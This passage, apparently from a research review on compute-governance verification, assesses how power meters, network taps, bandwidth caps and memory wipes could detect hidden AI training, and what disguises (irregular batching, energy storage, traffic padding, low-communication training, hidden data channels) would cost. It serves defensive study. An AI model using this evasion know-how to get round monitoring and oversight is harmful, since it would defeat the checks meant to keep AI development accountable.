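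A second version keeps the average batch size the same as in ordinary training, so the model gets the normal number of updates. It hid 73 percent of windows and had a learning cost of 93 percent. Tuning the optimizer separately for ordinary and disguised training reduced the learning cost to 81 percent. The tuning has no obvious effect on power draw, so the disguise should still hide about the same share of windows.

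*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that irregular batches require 93 to 267 percent more compute, but a verifier should not treat the upper end as likely. The second version uses less compute and is better hidden, so a rational operator would never choose the first. The relevant figure from these experiments is the 81 percent increase, a compute multiplier of 1.81, which would extend a one-week run on 1,600 chips to nearly 13 days.

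The formula is even less accurate for the second version. With the noise scale that Kimpson and colleagues measured, it gives a learning cost of only about 25 percent, less than a third of the cost they measured. Irregular batches therefore seem to harm learning in ways that the formula omits. This favors the verifier if the same harm appears in larger models. If the formula were more accurate for large models than for small ones, the disguise would require much less extra compute than the experiment suggests.

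A better detector would recover only some of the hidden windows. The tracker scores the single best path. A related method sums the evidence from all paths, which is optimal if the cadence wanders as the tracker assumes. In a fresh set of simulations, summing raised detection from 45 to 61 percent for the first version and from 28 to 36 percent for the second.

### A day of monitoring

If the five-minute windows were independent, no disguise in these simulations would go undetected for a day. With a 73 percent chance of avoiding detection in each window, the chance of avoiding it in all 288 windows in a day would be about 1 in 10³⁹.

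The windows of one run are far from independent, because the run keeps the same model, chips and basic cadence throughout. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each version of irregular batching, fixing each run's average cadence and background jobs for the whole day. Some runs were visible in nearly every window, while others were hard to see from the first window to the last.

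To combine the windows, the verifier needs a rule that accumulates weak evidence without also accumulating false alarms. They first give each window a p-value, the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1 percent of innocent windows look as suspicious. The test then converts each p-value into a factor

e = 1/(2√p)

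and multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

For an innocent facility, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1. Most windows shrink the product, because any p above 0.25 gives a factor below 1. Since the factor averages 1, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. An undisguised run that scores above all 5,000 comparison windows gets a factor of about 35 each time and triggers the alarm after two windows, or about ten minutes. A partly hidden run whose windows typically have a p-value of 1/16 doubles the product each time and triggers the alarm after ten windows.

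| Time observed | First version flagged | Second version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 1 day | 100% | 87% |

The remaining 13 percent of runs under the second version went undetected all day. Waiting longer would help with almost none of these, because the factors did not grow on average in 25 of the 200 runs. In some of them, the tracker flagged 2 percent of windows or fewer, close to the 1 percent it flags when no large run is present. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days, consistent with the intended rate of 1 in 1,000.

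The 87 percent detection rate is an average over runs with different cadences, and which runs escaped depended partly on the cadence. An operator who knows the detector could choose a cadence that is harder to detect, and so might escape more than 13 percent of the time. Changing the cadence may make training less efficient, since it depends on the model size, batch size and number of chips, but the simulations don't measure this effect.

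The test also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, an ordinary job with a regular rhythm could run for weeks and raise the product in every window, so a verifier would have to calibrate the test on recordings from that site. Those recordings must be free of hidden training, and Kimpson showed with his single-card monitor how an operator can blind a detector by contaminating its calibration recordings.

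### Simulated power and small models

The most obvious objection to these results is that they don't use power measurements from a real data center. The training half of the simulation has reasonable support. Ko and Zhu report that traces from their training model agree qualitatively with public recordings and with the experience of data-center engineers, although they could not test it quantitatively because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The inference half has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how AI services process requests and did not check it against measured power. Since the inference model determines the threshold, an error in it would change every detection rate in the study.

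*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) provides independent evidence that the swings exist in real facilities. It describes large, synchronized power swings across a data center when most of its accelerators work on a single pretraining job. This supports the claim that a building meter could register the rhythm of a training run that dominates the facility, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary inference would produce a similar rhythm.

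Experiments on a single card can't settle the question, because one card has no other chips to wait for. On a single NVIDIA A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cadence changed the power by only about 0.4 percent, compared with the 30 percent drop in Ko and Zhu's model. Kimpson's recordings of an NVIDIA H200 show that measured current can reveal training hidden in inference, but his monitor uses different features of the signal. Testing the tracker properly would require a training run across many accelerators with an external meter attached. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but don't yet have the equipment.

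Kimpson and colleagues measured the learning cost on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and say they don't know whether the cost would be the same at frontier scale. Under the large-batch formula, it could be lower because harder tasks make oversized batches less wasteful, or higher because frontier developers already use large batches and enlarging them further could waste more compute.

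The experiment also covered only a limited range of irregular schedules, and the second version cost about a third as much as the first. An operator with a larger budget could look for a third version. Until someone repeats the experiment with larger models and a wider search, 81 percent is best read as the lowest cost found so far, not the lowest possible.

The tracker searches only for synchronous training within a certain range of cadences, so it misses operators who give up synchronous training altogether. An operator who slows the cadence below that range must do more work per update, which means larger batches and slower learning. The verifier can also use longer frames to search for slower rhythms. Some permitted workloads produce a regular rhythm and trigger the detector, so an alarm calls for an investigation but does not prove that a model was trained.

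### Energy storage and the second meter

A battery or other energy store between the chips and the meter could defeat the tracker. If the store supplies extra power while the chips compute and recharges while they exchange data, the meter registers a flat load. The training run would keep its speed and its batches, so throughput and learning would be unaffected. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a store large enough to do this, but they accept that it would erase the signal at the building's entrance.

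The operator would instead pay for equipment. The energy store and its electronics have to handle the full swing of the load, every cycle loses some energy, and the store wears out. At one iteration a second, it charges and discharges 86,400 times a day. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), a study of scheduling to reduce power swings, lists the extra investment and faster battery wear as drawbacks of storage even for operators who aren't disguising their training.

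But honest operators also have reasons to buy this equipment, because swings of this size can damage transformers and generators. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that smooths a server rack's load with filters and energy storage. A 10-kilowatt prototype keeps the variations within limits that a grid operator might set, without any change to the training software. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites proposed grid-connection conditions that would limit how much a data center's load may oscillate. If such conditions become common, many compliant sites will have a flat load where power enters the facility, and a verifier can't treat smoothing as a sign of cheating.

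The remedy is to put a second meter between the energy store and the accelerators, where the load still swings, or to meter the store itself. The store has to charge and discharge in time with the rhythm to cancel it, so its own power flow reveals the rhythm. The store would even help a verifier with this access, because that flow contains little besides the swings.

How intrusive the remedy is depends on where the energy storage sits. If the storage serves the whole building or a row of racks, one or a few extra meters are enough. If it sits inside the racks, as in Jensen and colleagues' design, the verifier needs a meter in every rack. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, so the operator would have to accept a lot of foreign equipment, though far less than a probe on every chip. It would be easier to agree on the meters' positions before the storage is installed.

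Some operators smooth the load with software. The 100-megawatt cluster uses a small program that raises power between computing phases by keeping the chips busy. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this kind of disguise, and the tracker detected every run at every setting they tried. If a real cluster's software fills the gaps more completely than their simulated settings did, the meter would record a weaker rhythm.

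### How much hidden work an energy total can rule out

The tracker can find a training run's rhythm, but it can't determine how much computing the run performs. That matters if a rule permits small training runs and forbids large ones, because the tracker responds to both. For a verifier, the obvious evidence of how much computing took place is the energy used.

Energy use is a poor guide even to the type of site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously. A utility would notice that load but could not distinguish it from those of other large customers by size alone. The draw of 100 chips has no distinctive signature.

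For a declared chip, Kimpson and colleagues derived how much hidden computing a total can conceal in their companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The worst-case bound of 1.16 times the chip's capacity, cited earlier, comes from two limits. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With their measurements for an A100, and with a check on the number format of the declared work, the hidden work as a share of capacity can be at most the smaller of

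2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit. The 2.14h reflects uncertainty about the energy used per declared operation, so it grows as the operator declares more work. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the chip's power draw before it does any work. That power varied by 33 watts depending on what the chip had just done, and Kimpson and colleagues widened the range to 41 watts to allow for meter error. The second expression is the time limit, since hidden work can use only the part of the chip that declared work leaves free. The factor of 2 allows for a number format that the chip runs twice as fast.

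The two limits are equal when declared work fills a little under half the chip, where the bound is 1.16. At 90 percent declared use, the time limit gives a bound of only 0.2. A verifier who could confirm that permitted work keeps the chips almost fully occupied would therefore learn more from that than from the energy meter.

In the table, each further check or assumption lowers the worst case. The second and third rows each build on the first, and the last two each build on the row directly above.

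| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | up to 1.16 |
| The same, and hidden work uses a number format suited to training | up to 0.66 |
| Total energy and format, with the declared work rerun at a known clock speed | up to 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles the measured language-model calculations | up to 0.071 |
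| The chip was warm and in use throughout | up to 0.059 |

The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what the operator would want to compute. The 0.34 bound depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a chip that runs slower and at lower voltage uses less energy per operation. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than the energy total alone. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but nobody has built this into a verification system. In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chip's baseline power, and a trusted measurement of it would halve the bound to about 0.03.

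They also tested whether a cheater could exploit this uncertainty on a real chip. The honest run did the declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process. The cheating run did the same amount of declared work on data that takes little energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden computation. The verifier accepted any run whose energy use was within the honest run's normal variation, and this rule allowed hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity.

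That hidden work was arithmetic that uses nearly the least energy per operation of any the chip can do. The measured language-model calculations used about five times as much energy per operation, so the same energy would have been enough for hidden model calculations of only about 0.09 of capacity. This rough conversion suggests that the danger to a limit on training is smaller than one would infer from the 0.41 figure.

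Kimpson and colleagues read the A100's energy use from the chip's own counter. A verifier's external meter would also include the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would widen the uncertainty. The paper gives no bound for a whole facility, because the amount of work that could be hidden depends on how the operator chooses to spread the declared work over thousands of chips.

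## Network evidence: traffic monitoring and bandwidth limits

A large training run has to move data between servers, and a verifier can monitor that traffic for signs of training. The verifier can also limit the traffic, which slows training across many servers even if the verifier doesn't detect it.

### Gradients and tokens

When a model trains on many chips, each group of chips usually holds a full copy of it and works on different data. Each group computes its own gradient, and the groups have to average these gradients before they update the weights. A gradient contains one number per weight, so the amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, regardless of how much text each group has processed. Copies of a model that serve customers have no gradients to average, and each copy answers its prompts independently of the others.

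Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the network traffic of training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up 1.342 terabytes. A unit of chips that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds averages about 260 gigabytes per second. For inference, they assume two bytes per token and 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which is near the top of what current hardware can do. A unit of 72 chips then needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly 200,000 times less.

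This contrast between training and inference appears only in the traffic between copies of the model. Within a copy, the chips that share its weights exchange intermediate results on every forward pass, so the links between them carry heavy traffic during both training and inference. A verifier therefore has to measure traffic at the outer boundary of each group of chips that holds a copy.

Training and inference traffic also differ in timing and destination. Gradients travel in both directions between servers in the same cluster, in short bursts once per update. Inference traffic rises and falls with customer demand, and most of it goes between a server and the outside world. Loading a model onto a server also causes a large burst, but the data goes only one way.

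### What padding would cost

Adding dummy traffic can't make synchronous training look like a text service, because a text service sends far less traffic between servers than the training needs. Dummy traffic can fill the quiet periods between gradient exchanges, or make other servers look equally busy so that the training servers don't stand out. Both help only if the verifier already accepts heavy traffic between servers as normal.

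Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much altered communication slowed their disguised runs, so the costs below come from calculation. Filler that uses a link only when it would otherwise be idle takes almost no chip time, although the operator pays for the electricity and gives up spare network capacity. Filler that competes with the gradients delays them, and the chips stall until the exchange is complete. If x is the share of an ordinary iteration that the chips spend waiting for the exchange, and q is the share of the link that the filler occupies, the throughput cost is

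c = x · q/(1 − q)

Suppose the chips spend 20 percent of each iteration waiting for the network exchange. If filler traffic takes half the link's bandwidth, the exchange takes twice as long and each iteration takes 20 percent longer. If filler takes three quarters, each iteration takes 60 percent longer.

Filler also adds latency, the delay before each message arrives. One common method of averaging gradients passes data around a ring of N servers in 2(N − 1) steps, and each step waits for the one before. With 64 servers there are 126 steps, so a delay of 0.1 milliseconds per step adds about 13 milliseconds to an iteration, or about 1 percent if the iteration takes one second. A delay of 1 millisecond per step adds 126 milliseconds, or nearly 13 percent. Customers whose requests share the network would also wait longer.

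These overheads are moderate compared with most that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for other disguises. But padding changes only the timing of the traffic and leaves the volume suspicious, so a verifier who counts bytes can ignore the padding.

### An experiment with two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic between servers can be used to tell training from inference. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 accelerators, over a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds, and they averaged the readings over five minutes.

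The training workloads fine-tuned a conventional language model with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. The inference workloads ran models that produce text, images and short videos. The tests also included low-communication training, in which each of the two servers trains alone for a while and then averages its changes with the other's.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
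|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | almost none, with spikes of 0.15–0.2 GB per second |
| Text inference | about 10 kB per second |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Video generation | below 1 MB per second, with longer pauses between bursts |

The researchers used these readings to set two alarms, one for bursts above 1 megabyte per second and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Ordinary training reached at least 2,000 times the burst limit. Low-communication training cut the total data exchanged from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its spikes were still at least 150 times the burst limit. The hourly alarm matters because a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds can miss a short burst.

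Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic, but they set the alarms using the same workloads that they then classified, and they report no false-alarm rate. Legitimate image services could trigger the alarms. The image model handled one request every two seconds. At one request per second, it would exceed the 1-megabyte limit if traffic grew in proportion to requests. Even at the tested rate, an hour of uninterrupted traffic at the 700-kilobyte peak would total 2.5 gigabytes and trigger the other alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend tailoring the limit to the kind of inference and the number of requests.

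Inference in a real data center could also involve more traffic between servers. The text model fit on one server, whereas production services often spread a model over dozens of chips and several servers. Some also move a conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, from one server to another. A verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole group of servers or allow for that traffic.

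Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training on several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time. Their result is better evidence of accuracy than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment because they tested more disguises and measured false alarms. But it applies to chips within one server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment adds evidence that the signal is strong between servers, where a large run has to communicate.

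Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator runs both the monitoring software and the hardware it runs on. They see it as a way for companies within one country to build confidence, and say that a treaty between rivals would need more secure equipment.

### From an alarm to a cap

An alarm gives the operator a reason to fear discovery, but a hard limit on bandwidth makes a training run less efficient even if nobody detects it. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a limit of this kind called "Fixed Set," in which a small set of chips has fast connections to one another but no easy way to connect quickly to any others.

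Suppose the chips compute for t seconds between exchanges, and each exchange has to move G bytes through a cap of B bytes per second. If the chips wait for the data, and the exchange would otherwise take negligible time, the compute multiplier is approximately

M = (1 + G/(Bt)) · (1 + ℓ)

where ℓ is the learning cost. For a gradient the size of DeepSeek-R1's and a cap of 10 megabytes per second, one exchange in each direction takes about 37 hours. Computing for 10 seconds and then waiting 37 hours makes training more than 13,000 times slower. At 1 megabyte per second, each update would take more than two weeks.

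Low-communication training lowers the first factor by exchanging less data, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which may make learning less efficient. The experiment allows a rough estimate of that factor. At about 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run would have needed about 1.4 hours to move its 10 terabytes. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the low-communication run would need 28 hours to move its 100 gigabytes. It would therefore take around 20 times as long as ordinary training without a cap, not counting any loss in learning efficiency. The estimate could be off by a factor of two or more, partly because it is unclear whether the totals include each byte once or twice.

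A multiplier of 20 is far above 3.67, the highest measured for any disguise. It would stretch a one-week run on 1,600 H100s to about five months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that reasonable limits would slow training by a factor of roughly 100, but they do not report timing a run under a cap or how much a cap slows inference. Text inference used about 1 percent of the proposed limit, so a cap should hardly affect it, but a busy image service could lose throughput or need a higher cap.

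Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default cap of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes per second). The lower end would have throttled their image model at its peaks. A cap in this range would also slow model loading for honest operators. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it at 1 megabyte per second would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is approved and pass it on at full speed.

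In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each compute tray, one of the server units in a rack. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the prototype as a success, which is evidence that engineers can build such a limiter, but they don't report the caps it enforced or how much it slowed training or inference. Running the limiter on the card rather than the main server makes it harder to alter in software, although an operator with physical access could still try to tamper with the card or route data around it.

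Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. One goal is to detect network traffic above approved thresholds. Such tests matter because Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only one basic kind of low-communication training, and they name further advances in such training as the main threat to bandwidth limits. If researchers find ways to train well with much less communication, the same cap will hinder training less.

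### Training that stays inside the boundary

A bandwidth cap has no effect on training that stays inside the capped boundary. Chips that share one large model need fast links to one another, so the verifier has to allow a fast network inside some boundary. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for a treaty between rival states, suggests that a boundary could enclose as few as several hundred accelerators, a group it calls a pod. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a pod of 320 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about five weeks without sending any gradients outside the pod.

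Bandwidth caps suit a rule aimed at frontier-scale runs, which need thousands of chips, better than a rule with a low ceiling. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting each pod to the machines, memory, storage and outside bandwidth needed to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. This limits the size of a hidden run, but a pod large enough to serve a very large model can still train a smaller one.

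The verifier could also wipe the pods' memory periodically. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prove that a wipe took place. As in Monfared and colleagues' memory test, the machine fills its memory with data and the verifier requests samples under a deadline, but this method is meant to overwrite almost everything the machine can store. The machine generates the data from a random starting value that the verifier sends. The generated values depend on one another in a long chain, so an operator who kept old data in some of the memory could not recompute the missing values in time.

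After a wipe, the operator could reload only approved models at full speed. A hidden run would have to send its progress out through the bandwidth cap before the wipe. For a model with 70 billion weights, plus the two running averages that Adam keeps per weight, the saved data would total 840 gigabytes at four bytes per number and take nearly ten days to send at 1 megabyte per second. A weekly wipe would destroy much of the run's progress unless the operator compressed the data heavily or had a hidden place to store it.

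Wiping takes chips out of service, and the downtime depends mainly on whether the disks are wiped too. From tests on a tray of H200 accelerators, Amodo Design estimates that a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system needs about 43 minutes without the disks. With them, wiping a GB200 system takes about 24 hours, because a test drive averaged write speeds of about 160 megabytes per second instead of the advertised 4,000. A weekly wipe would take 0.4 percent of an honest operator's time without the disks and 14 percent with them. Moving the disks out of the pods would avoid most of that downtime, and writing to several disks at once might reduce it.

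### Checking what the traffic contains

A limit on volume cannot reveal which model produced the traffic. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, gives the verifier a way to check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the original data, but it doesn't reveal that data. *A system overview* combines such taps with sampled re-execution, which works as follows:

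1. The taps send the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the data itself, together with a list stating which hashes belong to which prompts and answers.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computing room inside its own data center.
3. Computers that each side has supplied for itself check the data against the hashes. They then run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.
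4. The verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. Otherwise the disagreement starts an investigation.

An untrusted accelerator can do the heavy calculation if it never receives the recorded answer. With no answer to copy, it can pass the comparison only by running the model.

This procedure defeats padding that matches real answers only in volume. Encrypted filler could pass a traffic counter, but the declared model would not produce it from the recorded prompts. The operator would have to pad with real answers, which require inference. At two bytes per token, filling a link at 2 gigabytes per second would take a billion tokens per second, the output of 100,000 chips at the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. Images and videos contain more data for the computing they require, so an operator whose service generates them could fill the link with less computing.

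Random sampling also avoids a weakness of the power and telemetry detectors, whose errors tend to repeat from one window to the next. The operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it cannot ensure that the checks always miss the forged answers. If 0.1 percent of the answers are forged, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 percent are forged, 300 checks give the same chance.

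The scheme is still a proposal. Companies already use taps to monitor stock exchanges and corporate networks, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite prototypes from Amodo Design and Ulyssean that use physical taps to verify AI work. But *A system overview* lists testing the whole scheme as future work and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

The reach of traffic monitoring also depends on where the taps are. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the network between racks captures traffic between racks and traffic on its way to higher levels of the network, but can miss data that stays inside a rack. Tapping the fastest links between chips requires splitting very high-speed optical signals without disrupting them, and Amodo Design is still studying whether that is feasible. Taps around a pod are easier to install, but they don't see training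 traffic that stays inside the pod. They would still help to expose such training, because they record prompts and answers, which provide the trustworthy token count needed for an energy audit.

### Mismatches, spare capacity and running costs

Running the same model on the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference may be enough to change a word, and every later word then depends on the changed one. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, the weights' number format, how the model is split across chips, and how many requests are processed together.

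*A system overview* proposes that the operator record all of these. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is one whole number per forward pass. Using this approach, the draft's author has exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The software was a proof of concept not optimized for speed, and a commercial service would run much larger models on many chips.

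Any remaining mismatches reduce what sampling can prove. If 0.1 percent of honest answers fail to reproduce, 3,000 checks will produce about three false mismatches, and an operator who forged 0.1 percent of its answers would add about three more. By the earlier formula for weak detectors, telling this operator from an honest one at three standard deviations takes about 9,000 checks. More checks do not solve the problem if honest faults come in clusters, for example after a software update that the operator forgot to record.

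Malfunctions also create a political problem. The checks deter little if an operator can pass off a forged answer as a malfunction, but the agreement may collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. *A system overview* therefore calls for the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step.

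Tolerating small differences also lets an operator hide data in its choice among the answers the verifier would accept. Packet timing and unused header fields can carry hidden data too. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), another version of their paper, Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway device that would strip this hidden capacity from outgoing traffic. They have designed the device and estimated the storage it would need, but have not measured how much hidden capacity would remain.

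Bandwidth limits can stop ordinary training even if they leave some spare capacity. Suppose 1 percent of the 1.4 megabytes per second that a 72-chip unit needs for inference could carry hidden data. At that rate, about 1.2 gigabytes a day, sending one DeepSeek-R1 gradient would take about three years, while sending a 100-megabyte set of LoRA weights would take two hours. Network taps and bandwidth caps are therefore much stronger evidence against pretraining a large model across many pods than against light fine-tuning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, and they warn that bandwidth limits may not stop either.

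The verifier's costs have to stay low for operators to accept the system. *A system overview* sets a target below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. Re-execution can easily meet this target. If the verifier reruns one answer in 1,000 and each rerun takes ten times as much computing as the original, the extra computing is 1 percent. The storage needed depends on how much other traffic passes through the taps. At 1.4 megabytes per second, a 72-chip unit produces about 120 gigabytes of prompts and answers a day, and a site with 1,400 such units produces about 170 terabytes. File transfers and administrative traffic use the same cables, and the cost estimate in *A system overview* holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests and answers.

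A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the sealed room. It would remove the risk of the verifier's equipment leaking the operator's secrets, but it takes far more computing. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Producing 3,000 such proofs a day would require 28 A100s running continuously, and each proof would cover only one pass of a model much smaller than those the leading companies sell.

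## Permitted workloads that already resemble training

Disguising training takes extra compute because the operator has to change training's normal pattern until it resembles permitted work. How much the pattern has to change depends on what the site may run. If permitted work already produces the same readings as training on a given channel, the operator needs no extra compute to disguise training on that channel. Recordings and simulations of ordinary workloads give some idea of how often this happens.

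### Arithmetic intensity

Engineers use the roofline model to find what limits a program's speed on a particular chip. It describes the program by its arithmetic intensity, I, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. If the chip can perform at most P operations a second and move at most B bytes a second, the program's speed can't exceed

min(P, I · B)

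On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit slopes upward and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. For example, a chip that can each second perform 60 trillion operations and move 4 trillion bytes reaches the flat part at 15 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of programs below that intensity, while programs above it can keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

Training mostly involves multiplying large matrices, so its intensity is high. Some inference is just as intensive. Rahman and Tajdari mapped the range that training occupies on an NVIDIA H100 and compared it with 286 configurations of permitted workloads on the same kind of chip.

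| Type of work | Configurations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading a prompt (prefill) | 115 | Nearly the same intensity in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Image classification with convolutional networks | 95 | Enters the training range as batches grow |
| Language models generating text (decode) | 30 | Limited by memory |
| Image classification with transformers | 19 | In the training range even with one image at a time |
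| Models with shortened number formats | 18 | Intensity shifts although the task is the same |
| The forward pass of training, run alone | 9 | Lacks only the backward pass and the update |

In total, 101 configurations (35.3 percent) fell in the training range. This percentage doesn't estimate how much real inference looks like training, because Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases and the result depends on how many of each type they included. Their language models were versions of GPT-2, which are hundreds of times smaller than the largest current models.

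The sweep shows that the compute overhead of a disguise depends on the declared work. If the verifier checked only arithmetic intensity, an operator who declared a chip for prefill could train on it without leaving the expected range. The same training on a chip declared for decode would fall outside the range, so the operator would have to slow it down or mix in other work.

Finer measurements can separate workloads that overlap on this scale. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each language model running inference and training with the same batch size and text length, so the recordings differed only in the task. Their probe still distinguished most of the recordings by task, largely because of the optimizer update.

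### Power records from working machines

In 2023, Patel and colleagues published power measurements of language models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as headroom, the gap between the servers' peak power draw and their rated maximum. Headroom was about 3 percent in training and 21 percent in inference, so a group of servers rated at 1 megawatt would peak at about 970 kilowatts in training and 790 in inference. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but training servers reach theirs at the same time.

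Later papers describe the same contrast. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey, notes that inference has less predictable power demands than training. *Lit Silicon* (2025), which studies uneven heating among accelerators, says that training uses nearly all the power provided for it and that its power use swings widely.

A verifier can't safely turn this gap into a threshold, because power draw varies too much within each category. Latif and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues, trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-weight language model on H100 servers, and power peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below the rated 10.2. Inference at Azure had roughly the same headroom, although the ratings may not be directly comparable. Data centers also cap the power of their chips for ordinary reasons, such as fitting more servers into the same power supply, and *Lit Silicon* reports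 that this doesn't slow them much.

Inference has also changed since 2023. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) studies services that run prefill and decode on separate accelerators. The decode machines draw steady power, which looks little like training, but the prefill machines are harder to tell apart from it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of servers doing only prefill under sustained demand repeats synchronized forward passes and may have a cycle like that of training. They say the same of offline batch inference, such as testing a model on a large set of questions.

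Vercellino and colleagues also took their own measurements at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They recorded H100s ten times a second while fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight language model with LoRA, training an image generator, and running inference on another 70-billion-weight model. The training jobs ran on up to 16 servers with four chips each. The recordings are public and could supply some of the measured data that Kimpson and colleagues' simulation lacks, at a rate fast enough for the tracker. However, the readings come from NVML and the processors' own counters, and the power profile for a whole facility comes from a model.

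Research computing centers have a similar classification problem. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released monitoring logs from an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, partly to help others detect policy violations. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the cluster has 224 servers with two NVIDIA V100 accelerators each and 480 servers with ordinary processors.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) adds labels to 3,430 jobs, which produced more than 17,000 accelerator recordings. Each job has about five recordings on average, all with the same label, so a test would overstate a classifier's accuracy if it split one job's recordings between training and test data. The logs show what researchers ran on a shared machine, which is the kind of data a verifier needs to estimate false alarms on permitted work. However, they contain no information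 about disguise, and they come from the V100, an old chip.

### Innocent loads that score as training

Kimpson and colleagues tested look-alikes in their facility-power simulations. They gave the verifier three classifiers that combined several features of the power trace, including the tracker's score. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. The researchers then set each classifier to a 1 percent false-alarm rate on ordinary inference and applied it to 200 five-minute traces of each of seven other loads.

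| Simulated load | Training? | Share flagged by the three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training steps with the update discarded | No | 100% |
| Gradients computed without a weight update | No | 97–100% |
| Non-AI program with a training-like cycle | No | 100% |
| Oscillating power controller | No | 100% |
| Inference with regular surges of requests | No | 100% |
| Training mixed equally with unrelated work | Yes | 100% |
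| Loosely synchronized training with a drifting rhythm | Yes | 47–100% |

Two of the three classifiers flagged every permitted workload more often than they flagged the loosely synchronized training. A verifier who had tested them only on ordinary training and inference would not have discovered this.

The experiment doesn't show how common such loads are. Kimpson and colleagues built the non-AI program by slightly altering their model of training, so it resembled training by design. They created the inference surges by raising and lowering the load by half about once a second, and real customer demand would rarely be so regular. The experiment therefore shows only that the detector will almost certainly flag permitted work if it has this rhythm.

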